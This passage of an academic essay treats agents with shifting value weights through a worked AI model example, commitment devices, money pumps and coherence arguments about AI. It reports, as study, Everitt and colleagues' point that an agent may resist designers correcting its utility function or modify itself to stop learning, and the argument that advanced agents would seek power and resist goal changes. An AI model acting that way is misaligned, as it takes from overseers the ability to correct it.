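Giving the present self a larger share can bring back the inconsistency, because the present self changes. Suppose each of the assistant's selves gives itself a share of 70 per cent. The calm self uses a weight of 0.58 on thoroughness and starts the long report. Near the deadline, the hurried self uses a weight of 0.42, which is below the 0.46 it would need to finish, and turns in B-minus. If each self gives itself less than about 60 per cent, the assistant delivers B from the start. The two selves never produce A as long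 as they favour themselves equally. To remove the conflict, they must give the calm self the same share at both decisions, and likewise the hurried self.

In Derek Parfit's original story of the Russian nobleman, the present self refuses to give its successor any share. The young man will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He regards his ideals as essential to him and asks her to think of him as someone else if he loses them.

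If the older man does ask, his wife has to decide whether he can release her from a promise she made to his younger self. If the young man could modify himself to make his ideals permanent, she would not face this decision, because the older man would still agree with him. It is hard to say whether that is better for the older man. Nobody would override his wishes, but only because the young man had prevented him from having them.

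In Hedden's version, the two selves' political gifts cancel out, so both would be better off with a binding agreement not to give. Averaging their views equally also favours keeping the money. But a young man who could fix his ideals would not need this agreement. He would still be on the left at 60, and he could give the whole $100,000 to left-wing causes.

### The case for leaving the later self free

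An agent that locks its weights also locks in any mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues point out that their realistic agent will resist its designers if they discover an error in its utility function and try to correct it. If the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent has a reason to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers the score it expects.

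In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) show that an agent can have a reason of its own to keep thinking about its values. They study agents that have only a rough idea of their options and can refine it by considering more specific versions. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. On reflection, the arborist realises that she wants it for the seeds and the baker that he wants the rind, so they can divide it and each get what they value.

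London and Mohseni prove that refining one's best option has positive expected value if refinement takes no effort and two conditions hold. The agent's current score for the option must equal the average score it expects to give after reflection, and it must be uncertain how good the specific versions of the option will turn out to be. An agent that chooses the unrefined option gets an average of its versions. If it can tell the versions apart, it can choose the best one, and the expected maximum of several uncertain scores is higher than their expected average. When refinement takes effort and brings diminishing returns, the agent should continue until the next step is no longer worth the effort.

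For the assistant, "deliver a medium report" might cover two equally likely versions. One is the fuller report F, which scores 9 on thoroughness and 4 on speed, and the other scores 3 and 6. Their average is S, with scores of 6 and 5. Once the assistant can tell the two versions apart, it can deliver F, which the calm self scores at 7.5. Fixing its weights to get A would then gain the calm self only 0.1 points, down from 1.9. The hurried self would also much rather have F than A.

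Refinement can remove a conflict between values completely. The assistant might discover that it can build the long report from material it already has, which would raise the report's speed score from 2 to 9. No other report would then beat it on either value, so both selves would choose it whatever their weights. London and Mohseni prove that reflection has some chance of revealing such an option if the agent's uncertainty allows for one, but they don't guarantee that it will.

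They also distinguish their results from the problem of coherence over time. Their results concern agents who work out more precisely what they already value, while the assistant's deadline changes how much its values count. But a similar argument applies to weights that change through reflection. Suppose the calm assistant expects that, after careful thought, it will give thoroughness a weight of either 0.9 or 0.5, with equal probability, and that it would endorse either result. If it fixes its weight at 0.7 now, it will choose A, which is worth 7.6 on average when judged by the weights it would have reached. If it reflects before starting, it will choose A in one case and B in the other, for an average of 7.85.

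The deadline shift fails London and Mohseni's condition about expected scores, because the assistant knows in advance which way its weights will move. If it expected careful thought to lower its weight on thoroughness, it would already have a reason to lower that weight, but it expects the change to come from a deadline, which gives it no such reason.

An assistant could use this as a partial test, blocking changes whose direction it can predict and allowing the rest. But random drift in the weights would also pass, since its expected change is zero, and the assistant would gain nothing by following it. The assistant also has to know what causes a change to decide whether to allow it.

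## Whether shifting weights mean changed values

Someone who takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when the sun shines doesn't have unstable values. She wants to stay dry and would rather not carry things for no reason, and the weather determines which choice suits her. A critic might say the same about the assistant. It always follows the same rule for setting its weights, whether or not a deadline is near. We can therefore describe it with a single function that scores pairs of a situation $s$ and an outcome $x$:

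$$V(s, x) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, v_i(x).$$

This function never changes. It gives the finished long report a score of 7.6 in one situation and 4.4 in the other, and the assistant always takes the option that scores highest in its present situation. On this view, the assistant has the same values throughout, so it can't be in conflict with itself.

Choosing differently in different situations doesn't prove that an agent's values have changed. But we can write a single function from situations to choices for any agent whose choices depend on its circumstances. For Hedden's nobleman, the function could treat his age as the situation and favour left-wing gifts at 20 and right-wing gifts at 60. The young man would still want to stop the old one, so the function doesn't show that the two selves agree.

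The function obscures the disagreement between the assistant's two selves because it doesn't specify whether $s$ is the situation in which the agent decides or the one in which the outcome occurs. In the umbrella case, $s$ is the situation in which the outcome occurs, so on a sunny morning the woman already prefers carrying an umbrella in the rain to getting wet. The assistant's weights depend on its situation when it decides, so its two selves score the same finished report differently, and putting both scores in one function doesn't reconcile them.

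### Asking the earlier self

We can separate the two cases by supposing the earlier self knows all the facts and asking what it wants chosen in the later situation. If it endorses the later self's choice, the two selves don't conflict, however different their weights are. If it would give something up to block that choice, they disagree.

The woman endorses her later choice and may even pack the umbrella in advance. The calm assistant would give up points on both values to get the device that forces it to finish the long report, so it objects to its later choice.

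Suppose a second assistant has the same function $V$, but its weights for judging a report depend on the situation in which the report arrives. Its designers might have reasoned that readers with a deadline need speed more than detail. Near the deadline, it drops the long report, like the first assistant. But while calm, it already prefers to drop the report if the deadline comes, so it would refuse the device even if using it carried no penalty. An observer who saw only what the two assistants did near their deadlines could not tell them apart.

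A fixed function also needs information that the original model didn't. If we take the second assistant's scores literally, it should start a long report intending to abandon it, because B-minus near the deadline scores 6.5 and S delivered now scores only 5.7. Halving both of its deadline weights would leave its choices near the deadline unchanged, but B-minus would then score 3.25, and it should deliver S. The first assistant doesn't have this problem, because each of its selves scores every option with its own weights. Anyone who redescribes an agent with a single function of situations and outcomes therefore has to say how a point in one situation compares with a point in another.

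An offer to pay is good evidence of disagreement, but a refusal is weaker evidence of agreement. The earlier self might find the price too high, or it might object to the later choice and still want its later self to be free to make it. The test also doesn't establish which self's weights should decide the choice.

### A plan that moves its own weights

Weights can shift a long way without any conflict if the shift is part of the earlier self's plan. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two people who jointly own a machine and want it to follow a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other. The economist John Harsanyi proved that such a policy maximises a weighted sum of the owners' utilities, with fixed weights. However, *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) points out that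 his theorem assumes the owners agree about how likely each outcome is.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. So before they see the cake, both prefer the second policy.

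The robot can't carry out that policy with fixed weights. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it cuts the cake in half whatever the colour. It always gives the whole cake to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, and to Bob if her weight is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot is indifferent between two of these options and could choose between them based on the colour, but one owner would still expect no more than 20.

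Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead multiply each owner's weight by the probability that this owner gave to what the machine has observed:

$$w_j(\text{after } o) \;\propto\; w_j\, P_j(o).$$

Here $w_j$ is the starting weight of owner $j$, and $P_j(o)$ is the probability that $j$ assigned to the observation $o$. If the owners start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight rises to 0.9, high enough for the robot to give her the whole cake. If each owner had been only 60 per cent sure of the colour, Alice's weight would have risen to 0.6 and the robot would have cut the cake in half.

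The rule follows from how the owners judge a policy before the robot observes anything. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake is red, so what the robot does with a red cake has nine tenths of the weight in her expected utility, but only a tenth in Bob's. The best policy for a red cake therefore gives her utility nine times as much weight as his.

This shift passes the endorsement test. The robot should refuse an offer to lock its weights at one half each, because each owner would then expect 20 instead of 27. Each owner also expects the shift to favour them. Alice thinks her weight will be 0.9 with probability 0.9 and 0.1 otherwise, an average of 0.82, and Bob expects the same for himself. If the robot gives their beliefs equal credence, it considers the two colours equally likely and expects Alice's weight to stay at 0.5 on average. The assistant's shift is different because its direction is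 known from the start. If both owners were certain that a deadline was coming, Critch's rule would leave their weights unchanged when it arrived.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) interpret the changing weights as probabilities. The machine acts as if one owner were right about both the facts and what to pursue, and as if it were learning which owner that was. Critch describes this link between facts and values as a fiction that makes the mathematics work. But he suggests that a person who combined several outlooks in this way might experience a shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question. Their priorities could change a great deal while they followed a single plan.

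The result is a limited guide to sharing a machine. Critch assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and no longer revise their own in response. The rule doesn't determine the starting weights, and a policy that serves only Alice is also Pareto optimal. Owners might misreport their beliefs to gain more influence. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob would rather have half of it, so the agreement depends on Bob being unable to give the robot new instructions.

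### Fixed weights that upset a plan

An agent can also be inconsistent when the weights of its values never change. Take the agent from the first section whose two values always count equally but have yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Suppose it can have 10 points on both values in year 10 or 12 points on both in year 11. At the start, it scores the two options as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9^{10}+0.5^{10})\times 10 = 1.75 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9^{11}+0.5^{11})\times 12 = 1.89,$$

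so it plans to wait for the 12. When year 10 arrives, the 10 points are available immediately and score 10, while the 12 points score only 8.4, so it takes the 10. It actually changes its mind in year 8, when the two options score 5.30 and 5.12. The self at the start would pay to prevent this.

Either value alone would satisfy Strotz's condition for stable plans. An agent with only the first value would always wait, and one with only the second would always take the 10. From ten years away, the second value adds almost nothing to either option's score, so the agent ranks the options as the first value does. By year 10, the second value counts in full. The agent still gives each value a weight of one half, but its relative weights on the two years have changed.

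Jackson and Yariv (2011) study this problem in groups in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, and note that the group could also be different motives within one person. In their example, Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. When their discounted values are added, 10 today beats 15 tomorrow by 20 to 19.5, but 15 in two days beats 10 in one day by 13.35 to 13. The pair therefore shows a present bias, although each is consistent alone.

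Jackson and Yariv show that a group whose discount factors are spread evenly behaves like a hyperbolic discounter. If the factors cover the range from 0 to 1, the average weight on a reward $t$ days away is

$$\int_0^1 \delta^t \, d\delta = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

The man who kept putting off his form used exactly these weights, so his procrastination could come from many motives that are each consistent.

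Their main theorem applies beyond weighted sums. If the members of a group discount at different rates, any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't simply follow one member must be time-inconsistent. Majority voting avoids this only by making the group's preferences cyclical, like those of the job seeker choosing among three jobs.

### Weights that have to move

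*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how bad the results of fixed weights can be. In its example, an agent chooses each day between work and play, and adds up their values with equal weights. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Total on the first day |
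|---|---|
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play forever | 1.00 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. If it never foresees this, it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no Markovian reward, meaning one based only on the agent's present situation and action, can combine the agent's values under a rule that works for any set of discount factors. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, is dynamically consistent, and is indifferent between two plans that are equally good by each of its values. It also assumes that every value makes some difference. To meet all these requirements, the agent needs a non-Markovian reward, which depends on what it has already done.

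One solution is to multiply each value's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Playing once more before working then scores 2.68, while working from now on scores 2.70, so the agent goes to work as planned. It only has to remember one running number for each value rather than its whole history.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, derive the same rule for groups. They show that a weighted sum of the utilities of members with different discount factors is time-consistent if and only if each member's weight changes in proportion to that member's discount factor. Under this rule, in the choice between 10 and 12 points, the weight on the value with a discount factor of 0.9 would rise to about 0.997 by year 10. The 12 points would then score 10.79, so the agent would wait for them.

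Millner and Heal trace the apparent contradiction between this result and Jackson and Yariv's theorem to an unstated assumption. The theorem requires the group to rank future plans the same way at every date, with time measured from that date. A group whose weights change doesn't do this, but it still keeps to its plans. For the same reason, Millner and Heal dispute an experiment in Jackson and Yariv (2014), *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, in which subjects chose payments for groups whose members discounted at different rates. Three quarters of the subjects showed a present bias, and fewer than two per cent were classed as time-consistent. But the subjects never revisited a choice after time had passed, so the experiment shows that they treated near and distant payments differently, not that they would have abandoned a plan.

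Millner and Heal use an example to explain why the weights should change. Twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who returns ten years later and again gives their futures equal weight will take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed more of her share. A planner with changing weights leaves the money with Bertha, because an impatient person's claim on the future shrinks as she uses up her share.

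Millner and Heal prove that the same planner's choices are exactly those of someone who gives a fixed weight to each sister's lifetime total, counted from the day of the inheritance. In this case the critic's redescription leaves nothing out, because the planner's earlier and later selves agree about what to do.

Critch's rule and the rule for discounting come from the same calculation. When an agent plans ahead, it multiplies each value's contribution to a later outcome by that value's discount factor and associated probability. The later self agrees with the plan if its weights have changed by those same factors. The assistant uses the same beliefs for both values and discounts neither, so its ratio of thoroughness to speed should have stayed at 7/3, but it falls to 3/7. That would fit a plan if the calm assistant's discount factor for thoroughness over this period had been 9/49 of its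 factor for speed. But then the calm assistant would have preferred B-minus to A near the deadline from the start, and it wouldn't have wanted the device.

An agent that is consistent in this way, like the one that plays once and then works forever, always follows the preferences it had on its first day. Pitis doubts that anyone should have to carry out the wishes of their ancestors indefinitely, and he proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent mixes its accumulated weights with the weights a new planner would start with. A number $\eta$ between 0 and 1 sets the share of the accumulated weights, so the influence of the first-day preferences fades gradually when $\eta$ is below 1.

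He tests this on an agent that, over its first ten steps, comes to value an occasional day of play instead of constant play.

| $\eta$ | What the agent does | Score by the first self's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |

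The first self loses little at high values of $\eta$ because it discounts the distant future heavily. If it plays once and then works for 30 steps, it does better than it would by working forever, whatever happens afterwards. With $\eta$ at 0.9, it would still give up points to stop its later selves from playing, but at most 0.095.

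## Whether shifting weights can be turned into a sure loss

An agent whose value weights shift may pay to undo an earlier choice, then pay again to restore it when the weights shift back. A trader who collects both payments is running a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent when offered but together leave it where it started, minus the payments.

Gustafsson introduces money pumps with a story about a new professor who prefers a full professorship to an associate professorship, the associate professorship to a better-paid assistant professorship, and the assistant professorship to the full one. He pays the dean $20 for each of three contract swaps and ends up with his original contract, $60 poorer. He can be pumped because his preferences are cyclic, though they never change. A trader can pump the assistant with only two reports because its weights shift, even though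 its preferences aren't cyclic at any one time.

### A pump with two reports

Suppose the assistant holds a claim to one finished report, which it will hand over at the end of the month. Until then, other work sometimes puts the assistant under deadline pressure. A trader offers to exchange A for B or B for A, and each exchange lowers the scores for thoroughness and speed by one point each. The figures in brackets are these scores, in that order.

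| Situation | Report held | Report offered | Score if it refuses | Score if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a deadline | A (10, 2) | B less one point (3, 8) | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Calm | B less one point (3, 8) | A less two points (8, 0) | 4.5 | 5.6 |

After two exchanges, the assistant again holds A, but with two fewer points on each value. Both selves prefer the original A, so the outcome is dominated. If scores can fall below zero, the next deadline starts another round with the same margins, because a fee lowers every option's score equally.

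The trader could charge more. The hurried self would give up as much as 3.1 points to have B instead of A, and the calm self as much as 2.1 to get A back, so a round can take almost 5.2 points. For any two options $x$ and $y$ and any two situations $s$ and $t$, the limit is

$$[U_s(x)-U_s(y)] + [U_t(y)-U_t(x)] = \sum_i \,[w_i(s)-w_i(t)]\,[v_i(x)-v_i(y)].$$

For A and B this is 0.4 × 6 + (−0.4) × (−7), or 5.2. The possible loss therefore grows with the size of the shift and the difference between the options.

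The trader can profit even when both selves rank two reports the same way. Both prefer the fuller medium report F to S, the calm self by 1.8 points and the hurried self by only 0.2. Near a deadline, the trader can offer S with a bonus of 0.3 points on each value, which the hurried self scores at 5.6, slightly above F at 5.5. Once the assistant is calm, it scores the improved S at 6.0 and will take back F less a fee of 1.4 points, at 6.1, so the trader's fee is larger than the bonus.

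### What the trader needs

The pump above needs the assistant to become calm again after a deadline, but a single shift is enough for one loss if the assistant starts with report B. While calm, it will give up a point to swap B for A, and near the deadline it will give up another to swap back. The naive assistant that abandons the long report loses in the same way without any trader. Hedden's nobleman changes only once in his life, so a trader could exploit him this way only once, while an assistant with a deadline every week could keep losing.

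The trader also has to make each offer when the assistant's weights would lead it to accept. Predicting the deadlines would help, and a client who sets the deadlines could run as many rounds as it liked. A trader who left both offers open all month would not need to predict them, but would have to know the assistant's weights to charge the highest fees.

The assistant must also fail to look ahead. Gustafsson distinguishes myopic from naive choice, and either is enough here. A myopic assistant judges each trade as if it were the only decision it would ever make. A naive one plans to exchange once and keep B, then abandons that plan when it becomes calm.

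Finally, the assistant must care only about the report it holds at the end. Someone who pays a fee to swap her summer coat for a winter one each autumn, and another to swap back each spring, also ends up with the coat she started with. But her fees let her wear each coat when she wanted it, whereas the assistant gains nothing from holding B for a week.

This condition also matters for attempts to measure exploitability from people's purchases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) studies an index of how much a trader could extract from a consumer, as a share of her spending. In the paper's example, a consumer buys one bundle of goods for 11 when a second would cost 8, and later buys the second for 9 when the first would cost 7. If she had bought each bundle on the other occasion, she would have paid 15 instead of 20 for the same goods, so the index is 25 per cent.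 Kader estimates the index for 396 households whose purchases contain such cycles. But a household might have needed different goods at different times, and the index doesn't distinguish this from a change in how much the household's members value the same final result.

### Selling commitment, then selling release

An assistant that foresees its next exchange avoids the basic money pump. Near the deadline, it knows that it will trade back once it is calm, so it compares keeping A, which it values at 4.4, with ending up with A minus two points, which it values at 2.4, and refuses the first exchange.

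If an agent foresees that its weights will shift, a trader can also sell it a device that binds its later choice. In the original task, the calm assistant will pay up to 1.9 points for the device that makes it finish the long report, but the seller can return near the deadline and offer to switch the device off.

Suppose the device and the release each take one point off each value. The hurried assistant scores the report it must finish at 3.4 and a late quick report, after both deductions, at 4.5, so it accepts the release. The report it turns in scores 1 on thoroughness and 6 on speed, three points below B on each value. With the largest deductions it would accept, almost 1.9 points for the device and almost 2.1 for the release, it ends up nearly five points below B on each value.

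The scheme works only if the calm self doesn't expect the second offer. A calm self that expected the offer would also expect the device to leave it with a report worth 2.5, so it would deliver S instead. A device that the seller can switch off is therefore worthless to a buyer with foresight, and an honest seller has a reason to give up the power to switch it off.

Even that may not be enough, because someone else might sell the agent a release from the contract. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, argues that a commitment contract works only if no third party undoes it. He adds that it would have to allow for many contingencies, and that it is risky if the buyer might have made a mistake.

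### Pumps that work despite foresight

Gustafsson designed several money pumps for agents that correctly predict their own choices. In his Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays at the start to avoid later decisions. Suppose the dean announces that he will offer the professor the associate post and then, if the professor refuses, the assistant post. He will make neither offer if the professor pays him $20.

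The professor reasons backwards from the last offer. He would take the assistant post over his full professorship, so refusing the associate post would leave him with the assistant post, which he likes less than the associate one. He would therefore take the associate post. But he prefers his present contract to the associate post, even with $20 less, so he pays the $20 to keep it. He could have kept it for nothing by refusing every offer.

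This pump also works with shifting weights, and it takes only two reports and one shift. Suppose the assistant is calm and holds A. A trader announces that near the deadline he will offer to exchange A for B without a fee, but that he will withdraw the offer if the assistant gives up one point on each value now. The assistant knows that it would accept the exchange when hurried, leaving it with B, which it now values at 5.5. It therefore gives up the points and keeps the reduced A, which it values at 6.6. Its forecast is correct, but it still ends up with a dominated outcome, because it could have kept A intact by refusing both times.

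Gustafsson also describes a Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, in which a longer series of offers makes the agent pay more than a million dollars at once. It requires that the agent's preferences stay the same when every option improves or worsens slightly by the same amount, a condition the weighted-sum model always meets. If the assistant's situation keeps alternating, a trader could announce the following four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

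| Decision | Situation | Offer | Score if it accepts | Score if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Keep A, less three points | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | Near a deadline | Take B, less two points | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | Calm | Keep A, less one point | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| 4 | Near a deadline | Take B, no fee | 7.5 | 4.4 |

The last column takes the later decisions into account. For example, if the assistant refuses the first offer, its hurried self will accept the second, which the calm self scores at 3.5. The assistant therefore gives up three points immediately. A longer series would make it give up more, without limit.

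Gustafsson prefers pumps in which the agent accepts the first offer, because they avoid a common objection to backward induction. The objection is that an agent that has already chosen irrationally might have no reason to trust itself to choose rationally afterwards. A rational agent never reaches the later decisions in these pumps, so his argument needs no assumption about how an agent would behave after a mistake.

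He also considers a pump in which the trader repeats offers that the agent has refused, up to a known total. A direct version with two reports doesn't work on the assistant. If the trader always offers each self the exchange it likes, an assistant with foresight refuses every offer but the last. It pays for that one exchange, which no later offer will reverse, and keeps the report that its present self prefers.

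Another of Gustafsson's money pumps uses an agent whose preferences are fixed but already dynamically inconsistent. The agent prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. He holds a ticket that has a two-in-three chance of becoming an even chance of $3 million and is otherwise worthless. If the ticket does become an even chance of $3 million, he will want to exchange it for a certain $1 million. Beforehand, he would rather not make that exchange, because it turns his one-in-three chance of $3 million into the two-in-three chance of $1 million that he likes less. He therefore pays to prevent the offer, which leaves him poorer whatever happens to the ticket.

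The upfront pumps work on the assistant, but they don't support quite the conclusion Gustafsson draws. Gustafsson keeps the agent's preferences constant throughout each pump, and uses this to answer Hedden's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma by arguing that selves with identical preferences should be able to coordinate, unlike the prisoners, who want different things. The assistant's selves also want different things, so Hedden's comparison applies to them. A defender of acting on present weights can say that the trader profits from a conflict between two selves, each of which ranks its options sensibly.

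Gustafsson replies to the related complaint that the agent can't make its later self refuse. He accepts that paying at the start is rational, but says he is criticizing the structure of preferences that made the payment necessary. For the assistant, the corresponding criticism would be of the shift in its weights. The loss gives both selves a reason to want the shift removed, but it doesn't determine which weights they should keep.

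### What competition prevents

Laibson shows how a single trader can use two offers to exploit a consumer who gives full weight to whichever day is the present and half weight to each later day. Her satisfaction is the logarithm of what she consumes. On day one, she cares equally about days two and three, and she wrongly expects still to do so on day two.

| | Day one | Day two | Day three | Total |
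|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she owns at first | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| After the trade on day one | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 5.83 |
| After the trade on day two | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 | 5.67 |

She is indifferent to each trade, so a tiny bonus would make her accept. The first trade evens out her consumption over the last two days, and the second reverses this when day two arrives. She ends up with less on every day than she had at the start. A sophisticated consumer with the same weights would avoid this loss in this example, because the trader has no profitable first offer that she would accept.

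Competition protects the naive consumer too. If several traders compete, she can exchange units between days one for one. She first trades to 3, 1.5 and 1.5 units on the three days, and later trades back to 3, 2 and 1, so she ends up where she started without a loss.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she owns, whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. The main idea is that each trade at market prices exchanges goods of equal value. If prices don't change and she spends everything she has, her final goods are worth as much as her original ones, so she can't end up with less of everything.

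In *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, Selden and Wei (2015) set out the theorem's assumptions. Consumers must forecast prices correctly, and their preferences must be time-separable, meaning that each self's score is the sum of separate scores for each date. Without time-separability, a consumer may give wealth away to control her later self.

Selden and Wei discuss a counterexample by Laibson and Yariv in which the first self cares only about consumption on day three. The second self gives consumption of $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ on the three days a score of

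$$\ln(c_1 + \alpha c_2 + c_3) + c_2,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, all prices are equal and nothing is consumed on day one. If the second self inherits 0.8, it spends 0.6 on day two and leaves 0.2 for day three. If it inherits 0.5, it leaves all of it for day three. The first self therefore does better by giving away 0.3. This is precommitment in which the agent pays by making itself poorer.

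The theorem also does not rule out losses that no trader collects. In *Safety in Markets* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson find that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for agents that mispredict their own behaviour. The assistant's one-point fee could be a cost of this kind. A naive assistant would keep exchanging A and B until the costs had used up much of their value, even if every trader only broke even. The theorem is also limited to markets in equilibrium, and Gabrieli and Ghosal show that dynamically inconsistent preferences can prevent an equilibrium from existing.

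Trade can still harm an agent who is protected from a sure loss. In another of Laibson's examples, the consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5. Competitive trade again leads her to 3, 2 and 1, even if she has perfect foresight. The total is still 6 and she consumes more on day one, so this isn't a money pump. But her selves on all three days prefer what she had originally. She trades on day one because the market will also be open on day two. If she waited, her second self would move consumption from day three to day two and leave her with 2.5, 2.33 and 1.17, which her first self likes even less.

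A commitment contract could prevent this, but competition makes such contracts harder to enforce, because if one trader agrees not to tempt the later self, another can make the offer. The upfront pump also fails in a competitive market, since nobody would pay a trader to withdraw an offer that his rivals will make anyway.

Selden and Wei identify another group of consumers that competition can protect. They call a plan effectively consistent if naive and sophisticated choice lead to the same consumption at all prices and incomes, and a single unchanging utility function would produce that consumption. Laibson's consumer meets this condition. At market prices, she spends like someone with permanent weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 on the three days, so she divides 6 units into 3, 2 and 1. Selden and Wei prove that, for two classes of such preferences, an equilibrium without money pumps exists even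 if the preferences aren't time-separable.

Effective consistency doesn't protect a naive consumer from a single trader who can make her personal offers. It also doesn't apply to the assistant in the original task, where naive and sophisticated choice lead to different reports. An assistant might often deal with a single client that controls both its deadlines and the available trades, and that client would be closer to Laibson's monopolist than to a competitive market.

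### Coherence arguments about AI

Yudkowsky and other AI researchers have used exploitability to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. They argue that an agent is liable to choose dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single utility function, and that sufficiently advanced agents won't choose dominated strategies. They conclude that such agents will act like expected-utility maximisers. Some go on to argue that these agents will seek power and resist changes to their goals.

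In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that none of the theorems researchers cite for the first premise establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but their theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. Arguments that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept losing bets involve dominated strategies, but they constrain its beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

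Thornley accepts that money-pump arguments could support the axioms, but says they rely on further assumptions. He mainly challenges completeness, the axiom that rules out incomplete preferences like those of Wentworth and Lorell's committees. An agent with such preferences might trade option A for option B, which it can't rank against A, and then trade B for a worse version of A. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Thornley proves that an agent with transitive strict preferences and foresight never has to choose against its preferences to follow this policy.

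The assistant could follow the same policy, but the proof wouldn't apply to it. Suppose it exchanges A for B near a deadline. Once it is calm, the policy forbids it from taking A minus two points, because it has already turned down A. This stops the pump after one fee. But the calm assistant scores the forbidden report at 5.6 and the one it holds at 4.5, so it has to refuse an exchange it wants. Like a resolute agent, it must be willing to act against its present weights. Thornley's defence of incomplete preferences therefore doesn't show that shifting weights are equally safe.

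One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* calls its title "straightforwardly wrong" and says, without giving details, that Thornley needs a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of deriving losses. Other defenders of coherence arguments complain that critics focus on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and neglect the rest. This is a weak reply to Thornley, who goes through the alternatives one by one.

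The AI Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments* page lists other contributions to the debate, including a toy coherence theorem by Wentworth and Lorell. In one listed post, Rohin Shah denies that coherence arguments entail goal-directed behaviour, while in another Katja Grace claims that they imply a force towards it. Grace's claim can be true even if Thornley is right about the theorems, but then the strength of the force depends on how often agents suffer the losses and whether those losses lead to changes in the agents.

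### Would training punish the losses?

Thornley notes that Gustafsson's conclusions concern what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is a prediction about what systems will be like. That prediction depends on some process that removes or changes exploitable agents. Laibson describes two versions of the same kind of argument in economics. In one, money pumps bankrupt vulnerable agents, so those agents stop mattering. In the other, we rarely see people making such trades, so the preferences behind them must be rare. Laibson and Yariv's theorem undermines both versions, because it shows that agents with inconsistent preferences can survive in a competitive market without losing anything.

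For an AI system, the process might be training. Training could punish the assistant's losses from a round trip only if it scored the calm decision and the one near the deadline together, whether in one episode or across several. Training might even create the shift, by rewarding the assistant for thorough work when it has time and quick work when it doesn't.

Even if training included both decisions, the pressure might be weak. If a suitable long task came up once in a hundred episodes, the one point lost by turning in B-minus instead of B would average 0.01 points per episode, which random variation in rewards could easily hide. The losses would matter more if training included an opponent that searched for profitable trades, or if the assistant spent most of its time on long tasks with changing deadlines.

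Training that did punish the losses might not produce fixed weights. The assistant could learn to refuse exchanges that it expects to reverse, or to keep to its plans, while its weights continued to shift. To avoid B-minus, it would only need to learn to deliver S. Neither A nor B is better than S on both values, so training that punished only dominated outcomes wouldn't discourage that habit. If the reward used the calm weights throughout, training would favour finishing the long report, but only because the designers had already decided that the calm weights were the right ones.

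A system that was rarely exploited in training could still face people who look for its weaknesses after release. If many customers use copies of the same assistant, one client who finds a profitable sequence of deadlines and offers could repeat it with every copy.

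## What people do when their priorities shift

Researchers have to infer a person's weights from their choices, whereas we can look up the assistant's in a table. A change of plan can also come from new information or a careless answer, so the most useful studies offer the same people the same options at two different times and change as little else as possible.

### Hot and cold states

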